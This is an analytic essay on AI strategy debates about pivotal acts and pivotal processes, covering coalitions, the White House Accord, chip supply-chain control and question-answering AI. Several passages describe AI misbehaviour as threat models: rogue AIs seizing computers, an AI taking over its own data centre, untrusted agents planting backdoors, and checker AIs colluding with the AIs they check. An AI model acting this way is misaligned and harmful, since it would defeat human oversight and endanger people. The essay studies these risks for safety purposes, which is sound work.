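As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose ten careless developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. If nothing changes, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving the next ten years, and its chance of survival keeps falling towards zero after that. If instead a fifth of the remaining careless developers reform each year, the chance of surviving ten years rises to 64%, and the long-run chance levels off at about 60%. Allowing for Kulveit's one-in-five chance that the process does nothing, the long-run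 chance is 48%, compared with almost zero if nothing changes, even though nobody takes a decisive step.

The improvement assumes that no new careless developers appear and that the yearly risk stays at 1%. Yudkowsky expects weaker and weaker groups to become able to build dangerous AI, and a steady supply of them would push humanity's long-run chances back to zero. Bensinger thinks AGI is an invention that at some point goes from not working to working. He also thinks general intelligence carries over easily from one field to another, as it did in humans, who can do chemistry without having evolved special brain machinery for it. If he is right, the yearly risk could jump while most developers were still careless.

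Kulveit attributed the disagreement to different expectations about whether change will be smooth or sudden, and about how likely disaster is if nobody intervenes. Someone who thinks disaster is almost certain has more reason to gamble. Bensinger rejected both explanations. He said he had no general theory that the world changes in jumps, and he compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock, which has little in common with a gamble. Kulveit suspected that the MIRI side's intuitions about sudden change had shaped which arguments it found.

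Events in 2026 give Kulveit some support. AI agents from several companies hacked into other firms, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), and these incidents were warnings that came while companies and governments still had time to respond. But nobody knows whether the most dangerous step will also come with a warning.

### When every part has to work

Bensinger also complained that processes encourage plans like Rube Goldberg machines, cartoon contraptions that perform a simple task through a long chain of steps. Kulveit called this a caricature. Bensinger answered that it was a matter of degree. A more complex plan, he said, is harder to analyse and tends to have more points of failure, and these drawbacks should be weighed against its benefits.

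The size of the disadvantage depends on whether the parts can replace one another. This table uses invented probabilities for eight actors who succeed or fail independently.

| How many of the eight must deliver | Plan succeeds if each is 90% likely to deliver | Plan succeeds if each is 70% likely to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 43% | 6% |
| Any seven | 81% | 26% |
| Any six | 96% | 55% |
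| Any five | 99.5% | 81% |

A single actor with the same 90% reliability would succeed 90% of the time. Dividing the work among eight actors therefore more than halves the chance of success if the plan needs all of them, but almost eliminates failure if any five are enough. If all eight are needed, each would have to be 98.7% reliable to match the single actor.

Real plans mix both kinds of work. Suppose three laboratories try to design a pulse emitter, and any one design is enough. Five governments must then each install emitters, because a gap anywhere gives a rogue AI somewhere to run. If each laboratory and government independently has a 90% chance of success, the design work succeeds 99.9% of the time and the installation 59% of the time, so the whole plan succeeds about 59% of the time. Adding a fourth laboratory would raise the plan's chance of success by only about 0.05 percentage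 points.

The actors are unlikely to be independent, either. Governments watch one another, and a change of leadership in Washington could make several of them give up together. If there is a 20% chance that some common cause stops all eight, even the plan that needs only five has at most an 80% chance of succeeding.

Actors can replace one another fairly easily in research, funding and engineering, but not in restraint. If seven developers hold back and the eighth builds an unsafe AGI, the restraint of the seven does not make up for it. A process that consists of everybody's restraint therefore belongs in the top row of the table, and Bensinger's objection applies to it fully. The objection is much weaker for a process that builds a defence that also works against holdouts.

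### A coalition of countries

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist behind Scientist AI, described something close to a pivotal process in a 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. He wants a coalition of governments to fund the most advanced AI systems. The governments could work with companies but would keep the final decisions, and a treaty with verification would let governments that don't trust each other cooperate. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, published a summary that includes Bengio's terms for the simplest version of the treaty. Members would develop advanced AI safely, would not use it to dominate others economically, politically or militarily, and would share its benefits.

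Bengio prefers several governments to one because power can corrupt any single government. He argues that if ten share control and one turns out to be a "bad apple", their collective decisions are more likely to stay sound. The advantage, as in the lower rows of the table, is that the coalition doesn't need every member to behave well.

His interviewer objected that ten or twenty governments could join forces to oppress the rest of the world, or that one member could later seize control. The interviewer added that leaders could use the AI against their own citizens, and that companies, unlike governments, do not yet have armies. Bengio replied that the treaty must state the coalition's mission clearly, and that ideally democracies would start it and other countries would join later. He did not guarantee that this would work. His proposal reduces the danger of a bad member, but does less to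 stop a coalition from dominating outsiders when all its members benefit.

The coalition would be multilateral, but whether it would be pivotal depends on who joins. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. If every country except the United States and China joined, the coalition would control about a tenth of the total. Even if all its members kept their promises, companies in those two countries could still build whatever they liked.

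Supporters think this problem can be overcome. The Paris Peace Forum argues that mid-sized economies could build competitive models by pooling their computers, data and researchers, and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Bengio hopes that a coalition could overtake the current leaders with a safer kind of AI, or at least have something valuable to bargain with. He would like the whole world to join eventually.

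If the coalition's AI were as capable and cheap as its competitors', other developers might adopt the design willingly, and the outcome could be pivotal. If they didn't, the coalition would be one more competitor in the race, and the others might speed up in response. Government funding has been modest so far. In September 2026 Canada and Germany jointly gave CAN$300 million (US$216 million) to LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, according to The Times of Israel's *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*. Bengio had told 80,000 Hours that training a full-scale Scientist AI from scratch would cost billions.

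Bengio asked for much more that month in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*. He said governments should agree to ban everyone, including states, from building AI capable of large-scale harm, and that developers should need licences, as they do in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. The ban would plausibly be pivotal if everyone obeyed it, but that depends on restraint by everyone able to build such a system.

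An older proposal by Bengio is closer to the immune system. In comments to a US government advisory committee, he recommended a network of research laboratories in which democratic countries would prepare countermeasures against rogue AIs. The network could be useful even if some countries never joined, as long as its countermeasures worked against an AI built outside the coalition.

### The White House Accord

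A more modest case already exists in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The White House now lists SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI. Each company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an independent external auditor, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee all this.

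The Accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines the companies have since accepted. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

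The Accord is multilateral in the sense that six competitors publicly made the same promises, but only one government took part and no Chinese developer did. The companies also aren't dividing up a common task in the way Critch imagined. The text makes "every company" responsible for "its own technology", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor at Google can't catch a failure at Meta, so one company's controls can't substitute for another's. If each company's controls independently had a 90% chance of working, there would be a 53% chance that all six worked.

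The Accord is not pivotal. Its controls are meant to reveal when a company's own models misbehave, and none of them prevents anybody from training a more dangerous model. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It contains no penalties or means of enforcement, according to NDTV Profit, and doesn't establish who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

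The Accord could still be one of Kulveit's small shifts. Its text says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and a legislature would find that easier once the companies had auditors and written standards. Bensinger's worry about delay applies only slightly, because the Accord places the same demands on most of the leading American developers. It doesn't slow developers elsewhere, so if the controls became strict enough to cause significant delays, the signatories would have a reason to complain about foreign competition.

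### Whether a moratorium is a pivotal act

Some people in this debate say that a moratorium on dangerous AI development would itself be a pivotal act if it worked. In their view, a pivotal act does not require one party to act alone, and a long enough halt would improve humanity's chances enough to qualify.

They are right about the effect, but a moratorium that dozens of governments agree to and enforce at home is a pivotal process, because many actors produce the outcome. If one state were powerful enough to impose the same halt on all the others, it would have performed a pivotal act, even if it used only trade sanctions. The outcome could be equally good in both cases, but Critch's concerns about fear and concentrated power would apply much more strongly to the second.

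People who hold this view also doubt that a moratorium would last long enough for alignment research to succeed if governments had only today's tools to enforce it. Limited AI systems could help, for instance by improving computer security and chip tracking, or by speeding up medical research so that people lose less by waiting for more powerful AI. A question-answering system could provide much of this help, because people could build and install what it designed, but it could not make a government join the moratorium.

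A critic replied that any enforcement tool strong enough to extend a moratorium by many years would take most governments by surprise, so using it would be unilateral in practice and would destroy trust. That fear is reasonable for a secret weapon, but much less so for a better chip tracker that every member can inspect before adopting it. The other side answered that nothing physical limits how long a moratorium can last, since chips have to be manufactured, and that the obstacles are political.

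## The argument that no weak pivotal act exists

In item 7 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that no weak pivotal act exists. Such an act would have to meet three conditions. The AI must be weak enough to be passively safe, the act must prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later, and people must be unable to do the same thing now without AI. A better chip tracker, for example, might help a moratorium last, but it probably wouldn't save the world by itself. Critch, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about much else, quotes the item in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and says he believes it is correct.

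Any two of the conditions are easy to meet together. A chess program is harmless and plays better than any person, but it stops nobody from building AGI. Machines that destroy every GPU would stop everybody, and no human engineer could build them, but an AI able to design them would be dangerous. Armies could enforce a worldwide ban on advanced chips without any dangerous AI, but they would have no reason to wait for AI.

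Yudkowsky's example of an act that falls short is releasing GPT-4 on Twitter to give scientifically literate arguments about everything. This might improve public debate, but a careless company would still destroy the world six months later. If somebody stopped that company, an open-source project might destroy the world within a year.

### Why the conditions seem to conflict

Yudkowsky's argument has roughly four steps:

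1. Preventing everyone else from building a dangerous AGI takes a lot of power, because they don't want anyone to stop them and are about as capable as whoever tries.
2. If people can't do it today, the AI has to work out something that people can't work out for themselves.
3. An AI that can work this out can also work out how to do great harm.
4. Its makers therefore can't rely on its weakness to keep them safe.

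For the third step, Yudkowsky compares the AI to a driver. Nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well but be unable to drive blue ones, because both take the same skills. He thinks methods for solving very hard problems likewise carry over from problems we want solved to problems we don't.

In item 11, Yudkowsky argues that an AI couldn't learn any known pivotal act the way Go programs became superhuman, by practising one narrow task millions of times in a setting where failure does no harm. A developer couldn't sustain a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, and other people would notice its failed attempts to burn all GPUs before it had made a thousand. The AI would have to practise on something where failure does little harm and then apply its skill to a very different task. Its good behaviour would have to carry over too, and its developers couldn't test that beforehand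 in the real situation.

Christiano answers this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He expects early powerful AI systems to learn many smaller tasks that give quick feedback, then combine these skills in large projects, at first alongside many people. Companies already build airliners this way. Thousands of engineers have each practised their own part, although nobody has practised building a whole airliner a million times.

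In a conversation published in early 2022, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether nanotechnology could come about that way. Yudkowsky thought it would take steps that nobody can practise, such as discarding old generalisations and inventing new ways to pose a question. He added that a second AI couldn't supply the missing practice examples, because it would need the same examples to learn. Item 11 is therefore most convincing for tasks that require new concepts, and much less convincing for very large projects made of familiar steps. Even then, AIs that can finish such a project together may not be weak as a group.

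### The search for a harmless ability

Yudkowsky gives no proof that weak pivotal acts are impossible. Part of his evidence is that people have looked for one and failed. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed the question in two long chat sessions. Ngo expected that AIs could become much better than people at understanding the world while staying much worse at pursuing goals in it.

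The discussion began with AIs that only prove theorems. Yudkowsky said that if such an AI could save the world, finding out how to build it would immediately become the most important research there is. He imagined aliens who promise humanity an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. A shallow system might find such a proof by memorising huge numbers of proof patterns and searching very deeply. But he knew of no theorem whose proof would save the world without an offer like this.

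They then considered an AI that does science only on data it had no part in collecting, such as results from a particle collider it neither built nor ran. Yudkowsky thought this would be more dangerous than mathematics, because the AI would have to model the real world. It might still be less dangerous than an AI that designs its own experiments, since designing an experiment means searching for actions with particular consequences. Again, he couldn't see how to save the world with an AI restricted to data it didn't help collect.

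Ngo's best argument was that evolution shaped people to survive and compete with one another, and hardly at all to do science, so an AI as good as Einstein at science should be much easier to build than one as good as Einstein at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed but thought Ngo was underestimating how much the two abilities have in common. He was fairly relaxed about an AI with the general intelligence of a "village idiot" trained only on subjects like mathematics, but more worried about one at Einstein's level.

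Later that month, in comments on a write-up by Ngo, Yudkowsky said he could easily imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the end of the world. He saw a path to a pivotal outcome from designing nanomachines, but not from such a proof. He therefore accepted that an AI could do superhuman mathematics without being lethal. His argument depends on the claim that an AI able to stop other developers would be lethal.

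Ngo also suggested two political uses of AI. It could monitor AGI projects so well that the United States and China could work on a joint project without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it could produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs that frightened the world's leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky replied that countries would not accept enough monitoring for it to work, and that AI adds so little to monitoring that people could try such monitoring now. He equated sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst field in which to need an AI to be trustworthy.

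His answer about monitoring depends mostly on politics, which neither of them claimed to know well. His answer about arguments is too quick. A demonstration that an AI deceives its makers can persuade people because it is true and other laboratories can repeat it, which requires no special skill at manipulation.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated, later identified two underlying disagreements. One was whether AI systems will go quickly from harmless to dangerous once they acquire general problem-solving ability. The other was how easily politics, or harmless AI alone, could end the period of danger. Ngo said he still had to find governance plans he was excited about, and expected the search to take a long time.

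### Whether stopping others takes dangerous power

A reader of *AGI Ruin* objected that it is hard to prove a negative. Another replied with a more general reason to believe item 7. An AI that can disrupt every other developer's plans can presumably disrupt its own developer's plans too, for instance by taking control of the data centre it runs in, so it isn't harmless even if it never does so.

This is a good argument about disruption by force. It doesn't apply when other developers consent, because an AI that produces something they want to adopt doesn't have to be able to overpower them. It also doesn't apply when the force comes from governments.

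In his write-up, Ngo tried to estimate how much government effort various measures would take. He guessed that the United States and China could prevent any other country from becoming a leader in AI with about as much effort as it took to ban chemical and biological weapons. Yudkowsky thought this was completely wrong, because countries had little to lose by giving up chemical weapons, but many of them profit from AI chips. He thought making them stop would take threats of military action against former allies, and he compared the effort to the First World War.

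Carl Shulman, another participant, agreed that AI would be much harder to ban than chemical weapons. But he pointed out that the most advanced chips all depend on a single supply chain, which runs through ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing them. Yudkowsky partly changed his mind. He had thought that buying significant time would take an effort on the scale of the Second World War, but now thought that one on the scale of the First might be enough to control the supply of AI chips, though perhaps not for long. Both men expected that if ASML and its suppliers disappeared, the world would need between two and ten years to replace them.

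Controlling that supply chain would take a lot of power, as Yudkowsky says in his first step, but governments already have that power and have not agreed to use it. A weak AI could make agreement easier, for example by providing a way to detect cheating, and governments would then control the supply chain themselves. That would be a pivotal process, so item 7 could still be true of single acts.

Ngo himself became less hopeful about such measures. He thought governments and wider society would probably put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into fighting COVID-19. After comparing that with what his proposals required, he decided he had been too optimistic about AI governance. But he found Yudkowsky's arguments about how intelligence works less convincing than he had expected.

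### Safety without weakness

Item 7 concerns AI that is safe because it is weak. Bengio and his colleagues claim that the Scientist AI can be safe even if it is very capable, because it has no goals. A weak AI is harmless whoever uses it, but a malicious user could ask the Scientist AI how to make a pathogen, so a pivotal act performed with its help would not be weak. If the design works, though, nobody needs a weak pivotal act, and item 7 could be true but unimportant.

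In 2021 Ngo proposed something similar, a system that writes plans for people to read but doesn't carry them out, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it at length. Yudkowsky answered that the danger comes from the work, not from the kind of mind that does it. He argued that a plan that can save the world has to steer events to a particular outcome past many obstacles, and would be just as dangerous coming from a malfunctioning time machine with no mind at all. He compared asking for a planner without this property to asking for "nonwet water".

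Soares explained the point with the example of a plan for founding a company. If the plan would make its owner rich in almost any circumstances, it must include very good methods for dealing with competitors and correcting mistakes. The same methods would work for almost any other aim, so someone who can't follow the whole plan can't tell which aim it serves.

Ngo then suggested a planner that works only on hypothetical situations, without pursuing goals in the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that this made sense and might be somewhat safer. But a user could describe the real world to it as a hypothetical, and it would produce the same dangerous plans as any other planner. Ngo also hoped to train a planner that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky said that a designer of nanomachines that spent 1% of its time thinking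 about how to kill its operators would be lethal.

These objections apply most clearly to a system that searches for plans and picks the one with the best result. The Scientist AI instead returns a probability for a statement that somebody else supplies. But if its users had another program generate ten million plans and kept the one with the highest predicted chance of success, they would bring back the search that worries Yudkowsky. If scientists wrote thirty plans and asked about each, there would be much less selection, but they could only choose among plans that people had thought of. The system's lack of goals therefore protects people best when they do much of the creative work themselves. Yudkowsky's challenge to Ngo, to say which restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world, still applies to any such system.

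Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the debate for a newsletter, was more hopeful. In their later discussion, Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed about measures such as leaving people to carry out the plans. Shah conceded that these don't solve the problem for an arbitrarily intelligent AI, but he thought they raise the level of intelligence at which it could cause extinction. If people have ability *H* at some task, a pivotal act requires ability *P*, and an AI becomes dangerous at ability *D*, then the useful range is

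*H* < *P* < *D*.

Yudkowsky thinks that *D* is below *P* for every task that matters. Shah thought safeguards had a real chance of raising *D* above *P*. Yudkowsky replied that plans powerful enough to save the world remain dangerous in human hands, and that an AI whose plans are too weak for that is no more useful than a rock. Nobody has measured *P* or *D*, so each man relied on his general view of intelligence. Shah expected AI to improve gradually, which would give people time to notice it approaching *D*, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change.

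### Tasks that people could do, but not in time

When Yudkowsky says that people can't do something now, he means that they can't figure out how. But sometimes people know how to do something and still can't, because the work would take too long or cost too much.

Suppose a project requires 20,000 engineer-years of routine work and the world has 2,000 qualified engineers. They would need ten years, which is too long if somebody may build a dangerous AGI in three. With AI that does the work of another 8,000 engineers, the project takes two years. The AI doesn't have to be more skilled than a human engineer or invent anything that people couldn't.

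Yudkowsky made a remark to Ngo that seems to count against this. He said that if you went back to the sixteenth century and asked for one mRNA vaccine, you might as well ask for a hundred million, since the hard part is acquiring the ability to make any. That is true of the vaccine, but not of work that people already know how to do, where the only difficulty is the quantity.

Yudkowsky was also less certain than item 7 suggests that many shallow thoughts can't replace a deep one. In the conversation with Ngo published in 2022, he couldn't absolutely rule out an AI that does good science by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, though it would have surprised him very much.

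His third condition is much easier to meet if it counts tasks that are merely too slow or too expensive today. The other two conditions then become the obstacle. Eight thousand engineers who never sleep could do a lot of damage even if each was no cleverer than a person. And most large engineering projects don't prevent anyone from building AGI, however quickly they finish.

### Christiano's alternative

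Christiano thinks the search for a single decisive act is a mistake. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he names three ways aligned AI can reduce the period of risk: advancing alignment research, convincingly demonstrating the danger of unaligned AI, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. None of these has to be pivotal for the total risk to fall a great deal. He adds that looking for pivotal acts gives people an unrealistic picture of what AI companies should do.

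Christiano uses "free energy", the physics term for energy available to do work, to mean opportunities that nobody has taken yet. These could include badly protected computers, profitable trades and inventions that nobody has worked out. A powerful AI that arrived when many of these opportunities existed could gain money and computing power very quickly. If aligned AIs had already secured the computers, made the trades and developed the inventions, much less would be left for it to take. For example, if a rogue AI could break into ten million computers today but only 100,000 after they were secured, it would start with about 1% of the computing power it could seize today.

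Supporters of pivotal acts can answer with Arbital's complaint that people may add a great deal to a "large pool of goodness" without changing the outcome. Whether that happens here depends on what the rogue AI needs. If it must accumulate computers before it can do much harm, every repair slows it down. But if it needs only one way to make a lethal pathogen, closing 99 ways out of 100 may achieve nothing.

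In a related forum discussion, someone on Yudkowsky's side argued that humanity would need a pivotal act even if aligned AIs were as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones, because equal strength is not enough when attackers have the advantage. Someone replied that terrorists haven't found a way to kill everyone, and that as new technologies made destruction easier, states would build better defences and agree on stricter limits, a response that AI would speed up too. This reply is plausible if the danger grows gradually, but much less reassuring if one new weapon suddenly makes defence impossible.

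Aligned AI also might not use up enough of the free energy. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expected companies to make their money from early AI in lightly regulated businesses, and to leave house building and medicine largely as they were. Many opportunities in the physical economy would then still be open to an unaligned AI, which wouldn't respect the regulations that had kept the companies out.

Of Christiano's three contributions, using up free energy is the least able to end the danger, because it makes each rogue AI weaker but doesn't prevent the next one. Alignment research could end the danger by producing a safe method that everybody adopts, and demonstrations could end it by convincing governments to act. His proposal is therefore strongest as a combination, in which using up free energy keeps rogue AIs weaker while researchers or governments work on a lasting solution. If the combination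 succeeded, it would produce a pivotal outcome without any single contribution being a pivotal act.

### One task judged as an act and as part of a process

Suppose an AI reads customs records, suppliers' orders and job advertisements for signs that a country is secretly building its own version of ASML. Shulman noted that one of the company's most advanced machines has over 100,000 parts, many of them unique, so a secret copy would leave many traces. The AI only needs to read these records faster than people can, without inventing anything or persuading anyone.

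The system is about as harmless as an AI can be, and it does something people can't do in time, but it fails as a weak pivotal act because it doesn't stop anybody. A country it catches can carry on, and every existing chip still works.

An AI that is useless alone could determine whether an agreement between governments lasts. Suppose the governments along the existing supply chain have agreed to control who gets advanced chips. A rival supply chain would take up to ten years to build. If inspectors without AI would notice it in the seventh year, governments would have about three years to respond. With an AI that noticed it in the second year, they would have about eight, enough for negotiation and sanctions before anyone considered force. Governments would also have less reason to cheat if they expected to be caught early, and less reason to fear that others were cheating.

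Its value would disappear if governments ignored the warnings, or if AGI came to need so few chips that the supply chain no longer mattered. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a fixed task by a factor of 44 in seven years. Yudkowsky accepted that, at that rate, the great powers could keep control for seven years if they held all the training chips and AGI were as plainly dangerous as a nuclear bomb and as unprofitable to make more powerful. He worried that after a fundamentally new method appeared, they might have to control individual GPUs.

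## What answers alone can achieve

An AI that looks for signs of a secret chip supply chain produces only warnings, and governments still have to respond to them. Every question-answering system has this limit. Four questions help in judging how much of a task such a system could do:

1. Is knowledge what is missing? Armed forces already know how to bomb a chip factory, so they don't need an AI to tell them.
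2. Can people check the answer? If they can't, they have to trust the system that produced it.
3. Who carries it out? The system takes no actions, so the task needs somebody who is able and willing to act on the answer.
4. Does it work against holdouts? Some developers and states will refuse any agreement or safeguard, and one of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

| Task | Is knowledge missing? | Can people check the answer? | Who carries it out? | Does it work against holdouts? |
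|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing chip factories | No | There is no answer to check | Armed forces | Partly, since existing chips survive |
| Building machines that destroy every GPU | Yes | Probably not | One developer | Yes |
| Making AGI safe by a cheap new method | Yes | In part | Every developer | No |
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Yes, until November 2026 | Yes | Nobody, once the proof exists | No |

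The GPU-destroying machines would stop holdouts, but people probably couldn't check the design before using it. A proof is easy to check but wouldn't stop any holdouts. A question-answering system could do most to make the world safe if some task had an answer that was easy to check and would also stop holdouts.

### How answers become actions

A system that only estimates probabilities can still end up choosing actions. Bengio explained the method to Wiblin. Somebody asks an honest predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, and the answers yield a policy, meaning a rule for choosing an action in any situation. In its simplest form, the rule is to take the action with the highest probability of success:

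chosen action = the action *a* with the largest P(goal | situation, *a*)

Suppose a government wants a reckless foreign laboratory to stop training a dangerous model within a month. Its officials think of three actions and ask the predictor about each. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Chance that the laboratory stops | Chance that it stops and nobody dies |
|---|---|---|
| Offer the host country a trade deal | 20% | 20% |
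| Threaten the host country with sanctions | 35% | 33% |
| Bomb the laboratory's data centre | 90% | 15% |

If the officials ask only whether the laboratory will stop, the policy chooses bombing. A program that automatically carried out the top-rated action would then start a war, even though the predictor does not have war as a goal and has recommended nothing. If the officials also require that nobody dies, the policy chooses sanctions. Bengio's version of the question also adds a safety goal to the user's goal. When the program reports what happened to the predictor and queries it again, the two together form an agent.

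The outcome then depends on how well the officials describe what they want to avoid. A plan that placed the host country under permanent foreign rule without killing anyone would count as a complete success. Somebody would probably notice this if there were only three actions to compare, but nobody could read a million computer-generated plans. With that many plans, the policy would also tend to choose ones that the predictor has overrated. Suppose that none of the million has more than a 50% chance of working, but the predictor wrongly gives just one plan in 100,000 a 99% chance. Ten plans then get that rating, and the government, following the policy, acts on one of them.

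Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that asking the Scientist AI for plans could bring back the risks of agency, even though nobody trains it with rewards. Choosing plans with a high probability of success resembles maximising a reward. Whatever the goal, a plan is more likely to succeed if it secures plenty of money and prevents interruption, so such steps can appear without anybody asking for them. If a goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the search for a plan may find ones that satisfy the wording of the rules but defeat their purpose.

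One remedy they propose is the counterfactual question, in which the user asks how likely an event would be if the system's answer had no influence on the world, for example because somebody deleted it at once. This addresses self-fulfilling forecasts. Suppose depositors believe whatever the system predicts about their bank. If it gives the bank a 95% chance of failing, they withdraw their money and the bank very probably fails. If it gives a 2% chance, they leave their money in and the bank very probably survives. Either forecast could be accurate, so a system with a hidden preference could choose between them. A counterfactual question has only one correct answer, though it describes a world in which no depositor saw the forecast.

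The hypothetical situation must also be possible given what the system knows. The probability of Y given a situation X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X, so if X is impossible, the result is zero divided by zero. Any answer would then fit, and a hidden preference could again influence which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues would have the system reject such questions. They would also ask a second copy of the system whether revealing the first copy's answer might do harm.

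In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues apply the idea to training. They would ask the predictor only how likely an event would be if the predictor gave a particular answer, and repeat the question for other answers. They say that getting accurate estimates of this kind is still an open problem.

Counterfactual questions help much more with forecasts than with plans. A forecast can be useful even if it leaves out the system's own influence, but a plan is meant to be carried out. In the example, the government could ask all three questions on the assumption that nobody would see the answers. It would get the same table and could still bomb the data centre.

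Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting the public ask only about facts, and not about how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. Another copy of the system would filter out questions whose answers were likely to cause serious harm. Taken literally, the first two restrictions would allow the officials' questions, since whether bombing a building would stop a project is a question about facts. The filter would have to catch those questions, as well as any series of harmless-looking questions whose answers together formed a dangerous plan.

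### Whether people can check the answer

In item 30 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that no AGI can produce an output that would save the world and that people could safely use after checking it. If people can't already perform a pivotal act, the AI must have worked out something they don't know, at least that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. People therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything else those actions would cause. He argues that if they could, the AI would be much weaker than people in that field, because they couldn't be sure of seeing through even a human as clever as themselves who was trying to fool them.

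He gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct design for one and still not understand why cold air came out, because the design relies on physical laws nobody knew then. An AI's plan might similarly rely on unknown facts about biology or the human mind.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls this argument "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks experience in research and development shows that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. For example, someone looking for the two prime factors of 8,633 by trial may have to divide by 23 primes before reaching 89. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes only one multiplication, even if the person who supplied the factors can't be trusted.

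Christiano is clearly right about outputs like this, which contain everything needed to judge them. The product of 89 and 97 doesn't depend on later events. Neither does the correctness of a mathematical proof, or of a solution to a scheduling problem with exact rules.

Many useful outputs also need a trial. Engineers can test a chip design on a bench, and doctors can give a drug to a few hundred volunteers before millions take it. People can again learn a lot without first working out every effect. But trials are less reliable if the designer is trying to deceive the testers. Bengio and colleagues worry that an untrusted agent helping to design a safe superintelligence would propose code with hidden back doors. A program can behave perfectly in 10,000 tests and still contain an instruction to behave differently on a certain date. In most of the research Christiano has in mind, the people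 who produce results are not far cleverer than the people who check them, and few are trying to cause a disaster.

Yudkowsky's argument is most convincing for a plan that affects the whole world at once and can't be undone. Testing GPU-destroying machines on a remote island first would reveal little about how they would behave among eight billion people, and other countries would notice the test. The acts he considers pivotal are global and irreversible in this way, so item 30 is a strong objection to asking an AI for a complete plan to save the world. It is a weaker objection to a pivotal process. If one country installs a new defence first, the others can learn from its mistakes, even if nobody could have predicted them from the design.

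A probability on its own is harder to check than a proof, but people can compare a long series of forecasts with what happened. If a system gives 1,000 statements a 90% chance of being true, about 900 of them should turn out true. A good record is a reason to trust the system on similar questions, but a much weaker reason to trust it on a question with no precedent, such as whether a particular AI will stay obedient once it is far cleverer than its makers.

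Users of the Scientist AI could also ask it to justify any part of an answer in more detail. Bengio and colleagues expect that some accurate predictions would still be hard to explain in full. They compare the AI to a physicist who knows the laws that govern water and can also judge at a glance how it will flow, but can't put that judgement into words.

One AI could also check another. Fornasiere and colleagues want an untrusted generator to propose ideas and arguments and a neutral estimator to judge them. The generator could produce misleading arguments without doing harm, as long as the estimator recognized them as misleading. Yudkowsky warns in *AGI Ruin* that an AI checking another AI's designs might make a deal with it, for instance to let a harmful design through in return for half the universe. A checker that has no goals has no reason to make a deal, but people would have to know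 that it has no goals and that it can detect subtle deception.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics is the best test of how far checking can go, because a simple program can check a proof written by a complicated AI. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes requiring an AI to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, which a cheap and reliable machine would then check. The check would be just as valid if the AI had bad intentions.

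The weak point is the statement that the AI proves. Mathematicians can write proofs in a language called Lean, and a small program then checks that every step follows from the rules. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* explains that this check guarantees only the theorem as written in Lean, so a mistake in translation can lead the computer to approve the wrong theorem. Suppose a laboratory wants proof that a program can't send data outside the building, but the formal statement covers only the network cable. A program that sends data by radio could still have a valid proof. *Provably safe systems* assumes that people can model physical, digital and even social systems precisely enough to avoid such gaps, which is plausible for some software but very hard to believe for a society.

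Arbital describes a hypothetical system, the provability oracle, in which checking removes almost every risk. The design results from a dialogue about how an untrusted oracle might escape confinement and how its makers could stop it. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. A machine checks the proof and then discards it. The people learn only that the theorem is provable and never read anything the AI wrote, so the AI has hardly any means of influencing them.

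The entry finds no obvious way to save the world by learning that certain theorems are provable. Arbital argues that even if the oracle sped up mathematics, which alignment researchers use, it would be unlikely to change humanity's chances much, because mathematical progress has many other sources and alignment would remain unsolved. This conclusion is provisional. If a reader found a use for the oracle that would change humanity's situation, MIRI would make it a research priority.

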